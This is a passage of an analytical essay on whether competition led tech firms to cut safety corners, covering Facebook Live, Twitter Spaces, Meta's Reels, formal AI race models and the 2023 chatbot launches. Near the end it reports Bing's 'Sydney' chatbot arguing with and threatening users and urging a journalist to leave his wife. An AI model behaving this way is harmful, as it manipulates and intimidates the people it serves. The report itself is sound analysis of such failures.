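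All of these measures depended on someone noticing a problem after the broadcast had begun. In 2017 Facebook announced that it would increase its 4,500 reviewers by two-thirds, which the Benton Institute describes as a way to remove violent videos sooner, not to keep them off the site. In 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. By then Facebook was using AI to find dangerous videos and prioritize them for review, but according to its *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, the first user report arrived 29 minutes after the video started and 12 minutes after the broadcast had ended.

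The problem was still unsolved three years after the rush, so a few more months of work in 2016 would probably not have solved it. But Facebook could have restricted who could broadcast. Two months after Christchurch, it began to bar people who broke its most serious rules from using Live for a set period, one of the changes reported in Reuters' *Facebook restricts Live feature* (2019). These bans needed no new technology and could have been in place from the start, although they stop only people who have already broken a rule.

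Whether Facebook cut corners depends on what its staff knew and asked for. One unnamed source told the Journal that the company "didn't grasp the gravity of the medium" while planning Live, according to CBS News' *Violence on Facebook Live presents censorship dilemma*. Facebook had some reason to foresee the danger. In August 2015, the month Live opened to celebrities, a man in Virginia murdered two former colleagues and posted his videos of the killings to Facebook and Twitter. The videos began playing automatically in people's feeds (Mother Jones, 2019). But none of these accounts describes staff requesting a protection that managers refused.

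By the standard used here, Live was a rushed launch with weak protections, but corner-cutting is not proven. The link between those weak protections and Facebook's rivals is inferred from the timing of the launch and Live's resemblance to Periscope. The executives said they rushed because Live was already succeeding.

### Twitter Spaces

The case against Twitter is stronger, because employees say they raised the problem before the launch of Spaces, its live audio rooms. Dwoskin, Oremus and colleagues (2021) investigated Spaces in *Twitter Spaces is being used by the Taliban and white nationalists*, a Washington Post article. They relied mainly on anonymous current and former employees, along with some internal documents.

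Twitter was trying to catch up with Clubhouse, an app that let a panel hold a live conversation in a virtual room while others listened. Clubhouse grew to 10 million active users during the pandemic. Around the same time, the hedge fund Elliott Management bought a large stake in Twitter, gained a board seat and demanded faster product development. In 2020, Twitter's Spaces was a small experiment with roughly a dozen staff. It became the company's top priority, and by early 2021 Kayvon Beykpour, a senior executive, had moved more than 100 people onto it.

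As the launch approached, employees asked whether Spaces would scan audio for abuse. Managers told them the technology did not exist, and that Twitter's moderators could not listen to tens of thousands of conversations in many languages. Three employees said managers dismissed people who suggested slowing down to build better protection, or left them out of meetings. One remembered the lack of moderation coming up in at least five meetings.

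Dwoskin and colleagues state that Twitter had no plan for keeping hate speech and calls to violence off Spaces. According to one person who attended a presentation shortly before the launch, Beykpour acknowledged that users were likely to break the rules. He and other executives refused to delay the launch because they believed Spaces would help revive the company. In May 2021, Twitter opened Spaces to users with more than 600 followers.

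Within months Taliban supporters, white nationalists and anti-vaccine activists were hosting rooms, some with hundreds of listeners. Twitter's software scanned room titles for slurs, but hosts could get past it by misspelling a word. The software also recommended some of the abusive rooms to more people because they were popular. Twitter blamed this on a bug that it said it had dealt with. At first Twitter did not let anyone record rooms, so researchers struggled to track what people said in them.

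Twitter's spokeswoman, Viviana Wiewall, replied that safety had been a priority from the start of the project. She acknowledged that Twitter could not moderate audio in real time, and said that the technology to do so was either at an early stage or did not exist. Besides scanning titles, the company relied on users' reports. After the article appeared, she added that the plan for Spaces had included prioritizing reports of harmful audio, and that Twitter had set up a separate team to handle them. She would not comment on the internal disputes.

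Her point about technology is partly persuasive, because if nobody could scan live speech reliably, a delay of a month or two would not have changed that. But Twitter could have used the time to collect evidence on how people might abuse the rooms, which required no new technology. A former member of the team complained that nobody was doing this after months of development. Twitter could also have kept Spaces in its small trial until it had enough moderators to answer reports quickly. If the employees' accounts are accurate, the decision to go ahead meets the definition of corner-cutting, since they had asked for a delay and for better protection.

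The link to Clubhouse is an allegation by employees who spoke anonymously, and they blamed pressure from investors at least as much as the race with a rival. In one of the messages that The Washington Post obtained, Alex Khoshnevissan, who led Spaces, told his team to move with "existential urgency". But he wrote it after the launch, when the audience had dropped from more than 1.5 million in May to less than a million in July, and he was worried about losing listeners, not about Clubhouse.

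Twitter also ignored warnings when it had no obvious rival to copy. In 2021 it launched Birdwatch, a programme in which selected users added fact-checking notes to tweets, although its own experts had warned that conspiracy theorists could exploit it. The night before the launch, staff discovered they had admitted a supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory, according to The Washington Post's *Twitter can't afford to be one of the world's most influential websites* (2022). Another new feature, Tip Jar, exposed some users' home addresses when they sent payments. Twitter blamed PayPal, while employees blamed haste and pressure from Wall Street. These cases are some evidence that Twitter would have launched Spaces with poor protection even without Clubhouse, though perhaps later.

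### Why Stories went more smoothly

When Instagram copied Stories in 2016, it did not face a wave of reported violence or extremism comparable to those on Live and Spaces. This is limited evidence that Stories was safe, because harms such as bullying among classmates rarely reach the news, and posts that vanish after a day are hard for outsiders to study. Still, the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

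The time each company took to copy its rival is one possible explanation. Instagram copied Stories after almost three years, while Facebook Live and Spaces followed their rivals after little more than one. A longer lag gives a company more time to see how people misuse the original. But there is no sign that Instagram spent that time on safety, and with so few cases the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

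Stories are easier to moderate than live video and audio. A Story is a recording, so software can check it before anyone sees it, and a moderator can look at the whole post. Instagram's existing tools for photos and videos needed little change to handle Stories. Live video and audio reach people as they happen. Emerson Brooking, who studies extremists' use of social media at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told The Washington Post that Twitter had spent six years building procedures for removing dangerous content and then created a platform where they didn't work.

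Facebook was far better at stopping copies of the Christchurch gunman's video than at stopping the live stream. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million copies, 1.2 million of which it blocked at upload, but no user reported the original broadcast until after it had ended. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the tools work, since software can match copies of a video only after someone has identified the first one.

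The products that Facebook and Twitter copied had similar problems. An 18-year-old in Ohio streamed the rape of her friend on Periscope in February 2016, before Facebook Live was available worldwide, and Mic's *A timeline of terrible events broadcast on Facebook Live* describes a young Frenchwoman's suicide on Periscope. Clubhouse and Spaces had similar problems with extremists. If the originals failed in the same way as the copies, copying cannot be the main reason. Competition may still have contributed, because Periscope and Meerkat were racing each other and all of these companies wanted to grow quickly.

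Copying may instead have done its damage by spreading a feature that nobody knew how to moderate. Clubhouse was a new, invitation-only app, while Twitter had more than 200 million daily users and Facebook more than a billion.

### What being late to TikTok cost

TikTok, which recommends short videos based on what each user seems to enjoy, arrived in the United States in 2018. Much of what is known about Facebook's response comes from the antitrust case *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia examined Meta's internal estimates. Young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread among them. By 2021 Meta calculated that TikTok was reducing the time active users spent on Facebook by 4 to 7 per cent overall, and by 17 to 26 per cent among those who had downloaded it. A document for Meta's board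 forecast a loss of $3 billion in advertising revenue.

The court found that Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021 to defend its business, "copying TikTok to keep users on Meta's apps". When Meta withheld Reels from a control group of Instagram users, people with Reels spent 48 per cent more time on the app than those without it and were about 5 per cent less likely to stop using it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that in 17 years at the company he had seen no set of features do better in that kind of test.

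TikTok copied its rivals too, adding tools for finding and messaging friends, and Mosseri said that the companies had "met in the middle". TikTok told Australian regulators that its videos, Reels and YouTube's Shorts were deliberately almost indistinguishable. By January 2025 Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends.

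The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, had argued that Meta held a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family, and had protected it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. On 18 November 2025 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Key Excerpts*), Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because the platforms had converged. The commission had to prove that Meta had a current monopoly, not one in 2012, and he found that TikTok and YouTube were in the same market.

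Boasberg thought the best evidence came from an experiment with 6,000 people. John List, an economist who testified for Meta, paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, and tracked which apps they used instead. Among people paid to use Instagram less, TikTok's share of the time they saved was 2.7 times its earlier share of their phone time. Boasberg ruled only on how to define the market and on Meta's present power in it, so he did not decide whether Meta had bought its rivals unlawfully or whether Reels was safe.

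TikTok showed Meta's executives that a platform shift was a real threat. Tom Alison, who took charge of Facebook in 2021, testified that its biggest problem then was that people were using it less, mainly because of TikTok. According to the index of the Tech Emails archive, Zuckerberg wrote in April 2022 that he saw no way for the company to succeed as it needed to if the Facebook app faltered, even if Instagram and WhatsApp did well. He later brought up having missed Snapchat and TikTok when he pressed his staff about chatbots.

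The record only partly supports their fear of being late. TikTok took a lot of user time and money from Meta, so lateness did hurt the company. But Meta launched Reels two years late and still made it the most-used part of Facebook and Instagram, as a company with billions of existing users often can. The estimates measure the effect of TikTok's growth over several years, so they don't show what Meta would have lost by launching Reels a month later, and a safety test usually causes a delay closer to that.

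## 2013 to 2022: the first models of an AI race

While social platforms were copying one another's features, a few researchers were studying a race to build an AI powerful enough to transform the world. They wrote the first race models for AI, which are mathematical models in which several developers compete for a prize and choose between speed and safety. Unlike firms in the older patent models, these developers can win sooner by making a worse invention, so the models bear directly on whether competition makes companies careless.

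### A race that carelessness can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.

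The winner's safety level, s, is also the probability that its AI succeeds. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.6 and team B has 0.4. If both choose full safety, A scores −0.4 and B scores −0.6, so A wins without a disaster. B can beat a fully safe A only by setting its own safety below 0.8, since at 0.8 the two teams tie at −0.4. If B won this way, the risk of disaster would be more than 20 per cent.

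Whether B takes that risk depends on enmity. At an enmity of 1, B gets nothing if A wins and almost 0.8 if it undercuts A, so it undercuts. A can retake the lead by lowering its own safety a little, B can respond, and this continues until B has no precautions left to drop. A's safety level is then 0.2, which makes its score equal to B's, and A wins because it is the more capable team. A would have won without the undercutting, but the chance of disaster is now 80 per cent.

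At an enmity of 0.5, the undercutting stops sooner. Once A's safety has fallen to 0.4, B expects a payoff of 0.2 (half of 0.4) from letting A win. B could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would lower its expected payoff, so it stops there and the risk settles at 60 per cent. At an enmity of 0.2, B expects 0.8 from letting a fully safe A win and slightly less than 0.8 from undercutting it, so the undercutting never starts.

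In all these outcomes, which are Nash equilibria, the most capable team wins with a safety level of Δ/e if the teams know one another's capabilities. Here Δ (delta) is the winner's lead over the second team. If that lead is at least e, the winner can be fully safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, x, and so can't tell how far ahead or behind they are. Each team chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), or full safety if x is at least as large as the divisor. With two teams (n = 2) and an enmity of 1 (e = 1), the divisor is 2, so A would choose 0.3 and B would choose 0.2.

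Teams that don't know even their own capability all choose the same safety level, μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least en. If a team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster. With two teams, and with μ and e both equal to 1, the gain and the loss are each 0.005 when safety is 0.5, so neither team benefits from lowering it further. The three researchers thought this ignorance was realistic in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

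Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have gives the chance of disaster in each case.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only its own capability | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Every team's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

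### When rivals, enmity and knowledge add to the danger

The next table puts numbers into these formulas. Skill largely decides the race when μ is high, but a team can gain a lot by dropping its precautions when μ is low.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Risk knowing nothing | Risk knowing own capability | Risk knowing all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
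| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more risk. With five teams, the second-best is likely to be close behind the best, and each team has less to lose by taking risks because it is less likely to win. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and the winner of five is rarely weak. In the table, going from two teams to five at a μ of 6 cuts the risk from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

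Lower enmity never raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018, which Askell and colleagues quote. OpenAI said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building human-level AI first.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that the effect of enmity can also be reduced if every firm pledges to give away part of any enormous profit. Suppose the firms pledge half, and each values a donated dollar at 80 cents. Losing the race is then less bad relative to winning it, and an enmity of 0.5 has the same effect as one of about 0.28. In the example of A and B, A's safety level would rise from 0.4 to 0.72, cutting the risk of disaster from 60 to 28 per cent. The calculation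 assumes that firms trust the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to refuse.

The most surprising result concerns how knowledge of capability affects risk. The risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know more, because a team that can't see a close rival has no particular lead to protect or overcome. But knowing everyone's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own. In the table, at a μ of 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent with full knowledge and 78 per cent with private knowledge. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes large risks, while a team that can see it has a comfortable lead may not need to.

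In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager clarified the role of knowledge by modeling states developing a dangerous military technology. They found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed the extreme case, in which the smallest lead guarantees victory, so their percentages are probably too pessimistic for most markets.

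A product launch gives rivals this kind of information, because a company that tries a competitor's new chatbot learns roughly how far behind it is. As in the patent races, the pressure to hurry should be greatest if the company is close behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about states. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

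In the 2013 model, teams that all calculate carefully can still produce a disaster that none of them wants. The model does not measure how often real teams behave this way. It assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking and that every precaution slows the team down. Some real safeguards, such as Facebook's later bans on rule-breakers, cause almost no delay.

### Firms that copy whatever succeeds

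In their 2019 research agenda, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts objected that Armstrong and colleagues' model left out how teams adapt over time and how rewards or penalties might change their behaviour. With Francisco Santos, they then built a model using ideas from the study of evolution. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019) presents the first version, and *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a revised one.

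In this model, firms race in pairs towards supremacy in some area of AI, which takes a fixed number of development steps. A safe firm completes one step per round and pays a small cost for its precautions. An unsafe firm avoids that cost and completes s steps per round, where s stands for speed and is greater than 1 (for example, 1.5). Both firms earn a small benefit along the way. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they finish together.

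A firm that skips safety precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The probability of disaster is p if it skips them in every round and p/2 if it skips them half the time. In each round, somebody may also discover its unsafe work, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

A firm follows one of three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then do whatever its rival did in the previous round. Firms sometimes compare themselves with others in the population and change strategy. Under the standard rule in such models, one firm copies another's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βD)), where D is how much more the other firm earns and β is how strongly firms respond to earnings. At the β of 0.01 that Han and colleagues used, a firm copies an equally successful one half the time, one that earns 100 more 73 per cent of the time, and one that earns 500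 more 99 per cent of the time. Firms also occasionally try a strategy at random. Strategies that earn more therefore tend to spread without any firm needing to work out which is best.

In one of the main cases, the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 steps, so the prize is worth 100 per step to a safe firm that wins it alone. This far outweighs both the benefit of 4 that a firm earns at each step and the safety cost of 1. The table gives a firm's average payoff per round from the prize alone, when s is 1.5 and the risk of disaster, p, is 60 per cent.

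| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Firm is unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

Two safe firms share the prize and get 50 each. An unsafe firm competing with a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which would be worth 150 per round. It keeps its winnings only 40 per cent of the time, so it averages 60. Two unsafe firms split that 60 and get 30 each. Being unsafe earns more against either kind of rival, so it spreads, although every firm would earn more if all were safe.

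Han and colleagues found two boundaries for races like this one, in which supremacy is close and the prize matters most:

- Firms as a group do better by being safe if p is greater than 1 − 1/s.
- Safe strategies spread if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

When s is 1.5, these boundaries are 33 and 78 per cent. If the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent, unsafe firms take over and earn more on average than safe ones would have. Above 78 per cent, safe firms take over. Between the two, unsafe firms take over and leave the whole group worse off, so Han and colleagues see a need for outside rules in this range. They warn that regulation could do harm below 33 per cent by preventing a gamble worth taking.

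That warning depends on measuring welfare only by the firms' average payoff. If a disaster also hurts users or bystanders, society may prefer safety well below 33 per cent, in which case the harmful range is wider than the formula implies.

The range is wide even when skipping safety precautions makes a firm only slightly faster. If s is barely above 1, unsafe firms still take over whenever the risk of disaster is below about 67 per cent, because a tiny lead wins the whole prize. More competitors make the problem worse, because one unsafe firm is enough to beat all the safe ones. Extending the two-firm calculation to groups of five, with s again 1.5, raises the upper boundary from 78 to about 94 per cent.

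Starting safe and then matching the rival's behavior doesn't help in a short race, because an unsafe rival takes the lead in the first round and keeps it. In a very long race, the prize matters little compared with the steady benefits along the way, and matching becomes useful. Matching works best when unsafe firms are rarely caught, because a firm that responds to an unsafe rival by becoming unsafe too doesn't fall further behind. When unsafe firms are usually caught, a firm does better by staying safe whatever its rival does.

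Han and colleagues conclude that talk of supremacy being close could speed up a race and weaken precautions. Fear of a platform shift could likewise make a company that sells chatbots rush and take fewer precautions. Managers who expect the market to settle within a year will treat it as a short race, even if the firms go on competing for decades.

### Copying a strategy and copying a product

Firms in the evolutionary model copy how careful other firms are, whereas Instagram copied a product when it built Stories. A company can do either without the other. The Facebook executive who in 2012 wanted faster copying under a single privacy model was proposing to copy products but not their makers' approach to safety. A company could also notice that a rival had relaxed its rules and gained users, and relax its own rules without adding any feature.

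If copying a rival's features weakens safeguards, it is probably because the firm rushes to match the product. The evolutionary model describes a different process, in which careless firms prosper and others copy their approach to safety. Each process needs its own evidence. For instance, a memo recommending a competitor's looser limits suggests that the firm was copying a strategy, not that it was rushing.

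Companies would also find it harder to copy strategies than the model assumes. They can see a rival's product and estimate how many people use it, but they can rarely see how long the rival tested it. A company might wrongly conclude that its rival succeeded by skipping tests rather than by having more engineers.

Companies also don't see the average results that firms in the model compare. In the earlier example, if the risk of disaster is 90 per cent, an unsafe firm racing a safe one gets an average payoff of only 15, but the one unsafe firm in ten that escapes disaster gets 150. A manager who looks only at that firm will think carelessness is worthwhile. When harm appears years after a launch, even a careful manager may see the benefits of a rival's carelessness long before the harm.

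### Why safety can pay

The race models treat safety mainly as a disadvantage to the developer, but in many industries the firm that neglects it loses money. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early but don't usually race to the bottom on safety. In their 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues attribute this to liability, reputation and regulation, which together raise the "bottom" to a level the public generally accepts. They call this the most plausible explanation but do not test it, and they allow that an unidentified factor could also contribute.

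They start from a market where customers know how safe each product is and prefer the safer ones. A company that sells a dangerous product must then charge less or lose sales, and it may face lawsuits, a damaged reputation and stricter rules. If it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years, it has a selfish reason to be careful.

Reputation can change the earlier testing game. In that game, two firms earned 5 each if both tested fully, but a firm that alone shortened its test earned 6 and left its rival with 2. Suppose customers now notice when one firm is less careful than the other, and the careless firm loses 1.5 units of sales. It then earns 4.5, less than the 5 it would have earned by testing fully. But if neither firm tests fully, customers have no safer product to choose, and both firms still earn 3.

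Each firm should then test if it thinks its rival will, and shorten the test if it thinks its rival won't. With these numbers, testing is the better choice if a firm thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to test. Reputation therefore turns the dilemma into a problem of trust, which openness about testing could help to solve. Askell and colleagues recommend this openness, joint safety research, accurate information about shared risks, and rewards for meeting high standards.

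Liability can work even without trust, because a high enough penalty makes testing worthwhile no matter what the rival does. Regulation can do the same with a fine or by banning sales of the product until it passes its tests.

Askell and colleagues doubt that these forces are yet strong enough for AI. Even a company's engineers may be unable to predict how a neural network will fail, so the company may be overconfident and invest too little in safety. Regulators have the same difficulty, and a company may move to another country to escape strict rules. A court can't collect more than a company can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit does less to prevent the largest disasters. They also think markets and courts would do little if one company suddenly jumped many years ahead, because it could use its advantage before either had time to respond.

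Askell and colleagues compare two attempts at self-regulation by US industries, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Experts generally consider the nuclear institute more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. This suggests that voluntary promises between AI companies would also work better if an outside body could enforce them.

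Askell and colleagues assume for most of their argument that companies care only about profit, but they say they don't believe it. Many employees care about the effects of their work, and that usually pushes a company towards safety. They warn that describing companies as purely selfish may help to make them so, because a firm that expects its rivals to cheat has more reason to cheat first. Race models pose some of the same danger if executives treat them as forecasts.

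### What the models leave out

The early models end with a single winner. But companies that sell AI features launch new versions every few months, and the loser of one contest can win the next. Askell and colleagues discuss this possibility as a perpetual race. Repetition generally makes cooperation easier, because firms can earn trust and retaliate against a careless rival, but it also renews the temptation to hurry whenever two firms are close. They cite economic research in which one firm tends to end up far ahead in such races, which gives it less reason to trade safety for speed. Among newer models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms choose a new speed at every date, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) still assumes that safety reduces capability.

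In the early models, the losers can't copy the winner's product. Armstrong and colleagues give them only the satisfaction they take in a rival's success, and Han and colleagues give them none of the prize. Real followers can do much better, as Meta did with Reels. If a firm can build a profitable copy later, it loses less by coming second, which has the same effect as lower enmity and should make everyone more careful. But copying also shortens the leader's lead, which makes the leader less careful. In the 2013 model, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4. If copying halves the enmity, safety rises to 0.8, but if it also cuts the lead to 0.05, safety falls to 0.2. Products that are easy to copy could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous.

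In these models, the harm also falls on different parties than it does in an ordinary product failure. In the 2013 model, a disaster ruins every team equally, and in the evolutionary model it ruins the firm that skipped its precautions. When a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice, the user suffers first, and the company may lose little or nothing.

This can make a follower more reckless than the 2013 model predicts. In that model, team B, with an enmity of 0.2, had no reason to undercut a fully safe team A, because it expected 0.8 from losing and slightly less from winning. But if a disaster hurts mainly users and B loses only a quarter of its prize, B expects almost 0.95 from winning with a safety level just under 0.8, so it undercuts. After such a disaster, unlike a worldwide catastrophe, injured users can sue and other customers can leave. If B lost the whole prize that way, its expected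 payoff would fall back below 0.8 and it would again do better to let A win.

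## November 2022 to 2023: the rush to answer ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes essays in fluent prose. About 100 million people were using it two months later. Microsoft, Snap and Google each opened a chatbot to the public within four months of its release.

| Launch | Who could use it | Date in 2023 | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
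| Microsoft's Bing chatbot | People on a waiting list | 7 February | 69 |
| Snap's My AI | Paying Snapchat subscribers | 27 February | 89 |
| Google's Bard | People on a waiting list in the United States and Britain | 21 March | 111 |
| Snap's My AI | All Snapchat users | 19 April | 140 |

By comparison, Facebook took five months to follow Meerkat with live video, and at first offered it only to celebrities. The chatbot lags were short partly because Google had been building chatbots for years, and Microsoft and Snap used OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied both of those companies but also competed with them for users' attention, so Bing and My AI are less clear examples of feature imitation than Bard.

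### Why Google had waited

Google described a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and announced a more capable one, LaMDA, in 2021. According to Fortune (2023), Google stressed LaMDA's versatility but also warned of its risks. It gave access to few outsiders, including several authors it invited to test a writing tool based on LaMDA.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of Google's leading researchers, told executives that chatbots were the future, but the executives did not take their advice, according to Hummel in *The Dangers Of Google’s A.I. Caution*. The two researchers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters.

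Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) is the fullest account of what happened inside Google, and draws on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. Employees said Google had been wary of the technology's power and of the ethical problems of putting it into search. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for search ads.

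Some of Google's safeguards were weak before ChatGPT was released. Google pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, in 2020 and 2021 after a dispute over research. It then promised to double the number of people working on AI ethics, but two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of most products were still almost entirely voluntary. ChatGPT cannot have caused these earlier problems, so any argument that competition weakened Google's safeguards has to be based on what the company changed after November 2022.

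### Google's "code red"

By December 2022 Google's leaders had declared a competitive "code red". The next month, reporters saw an internal presentation describing a fast track called the Green Lane, which pushed the staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects more quickly. Google also planned to let development teams conduct some of their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. According to the reporters, the presentation set out Google's response to ChatGPT, which ties the looser reviews to a rival's product.

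Google scores its products in several categories before deciding whether to release them. In December Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, told her staff that products must still score 100 per cent on child safety. On fairness (Google's term for reducing bias), she suggested that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for a launch, instead of 99. Bloomberg does not report the scores that Bard received.

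Reviews can get faster without getting worse. One former employee said that engineers had struggled to get any access to Google's most advanced models before the code red. Gaurav Nemade, who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, told Bloomberg that he saw some positive changes from the pressure.

### Bing and "Sydney"

Microsoft had worried about falling behind in AI for years. In 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates that competitors' progress had made him "very, very worried". The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, and Confino (2024) credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI that year and another $2 billion in 2021, according to Fortune (2023), and promised billions more in January 2023. Like Zuckerberg's remark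 about AI spending, Scott's email shows a fear of being late but doesn't mention safety tests.

The first clear lapse came in 2022, when Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, then unreleased, on Bing users in India. It did so without approval from the joint safety board that it and OpenAI had set up to review models before release. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors about it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey.

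Microsoft denied in 2024 that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some had included results from an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the episode in court in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the model had not presented a huge risk, but that the company needed reliable processes as its technology grew more powerful, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

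The skipped review is therefore documented, but its link to a rival is only inferred. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022, so it can explain little of that year's testing. Microsoft may have been hurrying to overtake Google in search, or it may have thought the test was too small to take to the board. OpenAI's reviews could also fail for reasons unrelated to Microsoft. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a model to bypass a safety board.

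In spring 2022, ethicists and other Microsoft employees wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking, according to *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*, a 2023 New York Times article. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against adding the model to Bing without more training. Published accounts conflict on how much safety training the model had already received.

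Microsoft launched the chatbot on 7 February 2023, and Nadella told the audience that a race had begun. Within days, users found that it could behave strangely in long conversations. It called itself Sydney, its internal code name, argued with some users and threatened others. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, and it relaxed the limits over the following weeks. It explained that after 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or slip into an unintended tone. Capping conversation length requires no new technology, so Microsoft could have started with a cap if it had foreseen the problem. It had at least a hint of the problem in November 2022, when a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum that a Bing chatbot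 called Sydney was rude, although that chatbot may have run on an older model.

In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote the best-known internal message about the race. It came too late to explain the launch. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that when the industry shifts to a new kind of technology, the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. Golder and Tellis's study of pioneers gives little support to this argument.

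In his email, Schillace, a senior manager, used fear of a platform shift to argue for postponing repairs. He sent it a month after the February launch, and he named no particular safeguard in the passages The New York Times quoted. The allegations that Microsoft cut corners on the launch itself, and did so because of competition, rest mainly on anonymous accounts of OpenAI's warning and of Microsoft's greater willingness to take risks after ChatGPT.

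### Bard

Google announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. A promotional video showed Bard making a factual error about a space telescope, and Google lost $100 billion in market value after a demonstration that week, Fortune reported. The loss should have given Google a strong reason to test its products, but investors may also have sold because Microsoft looked further ahead, which would have given managers a reason to hurry.

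Google asked its employees to try Bard before the public could. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third that its answers about scuba diving could result in serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

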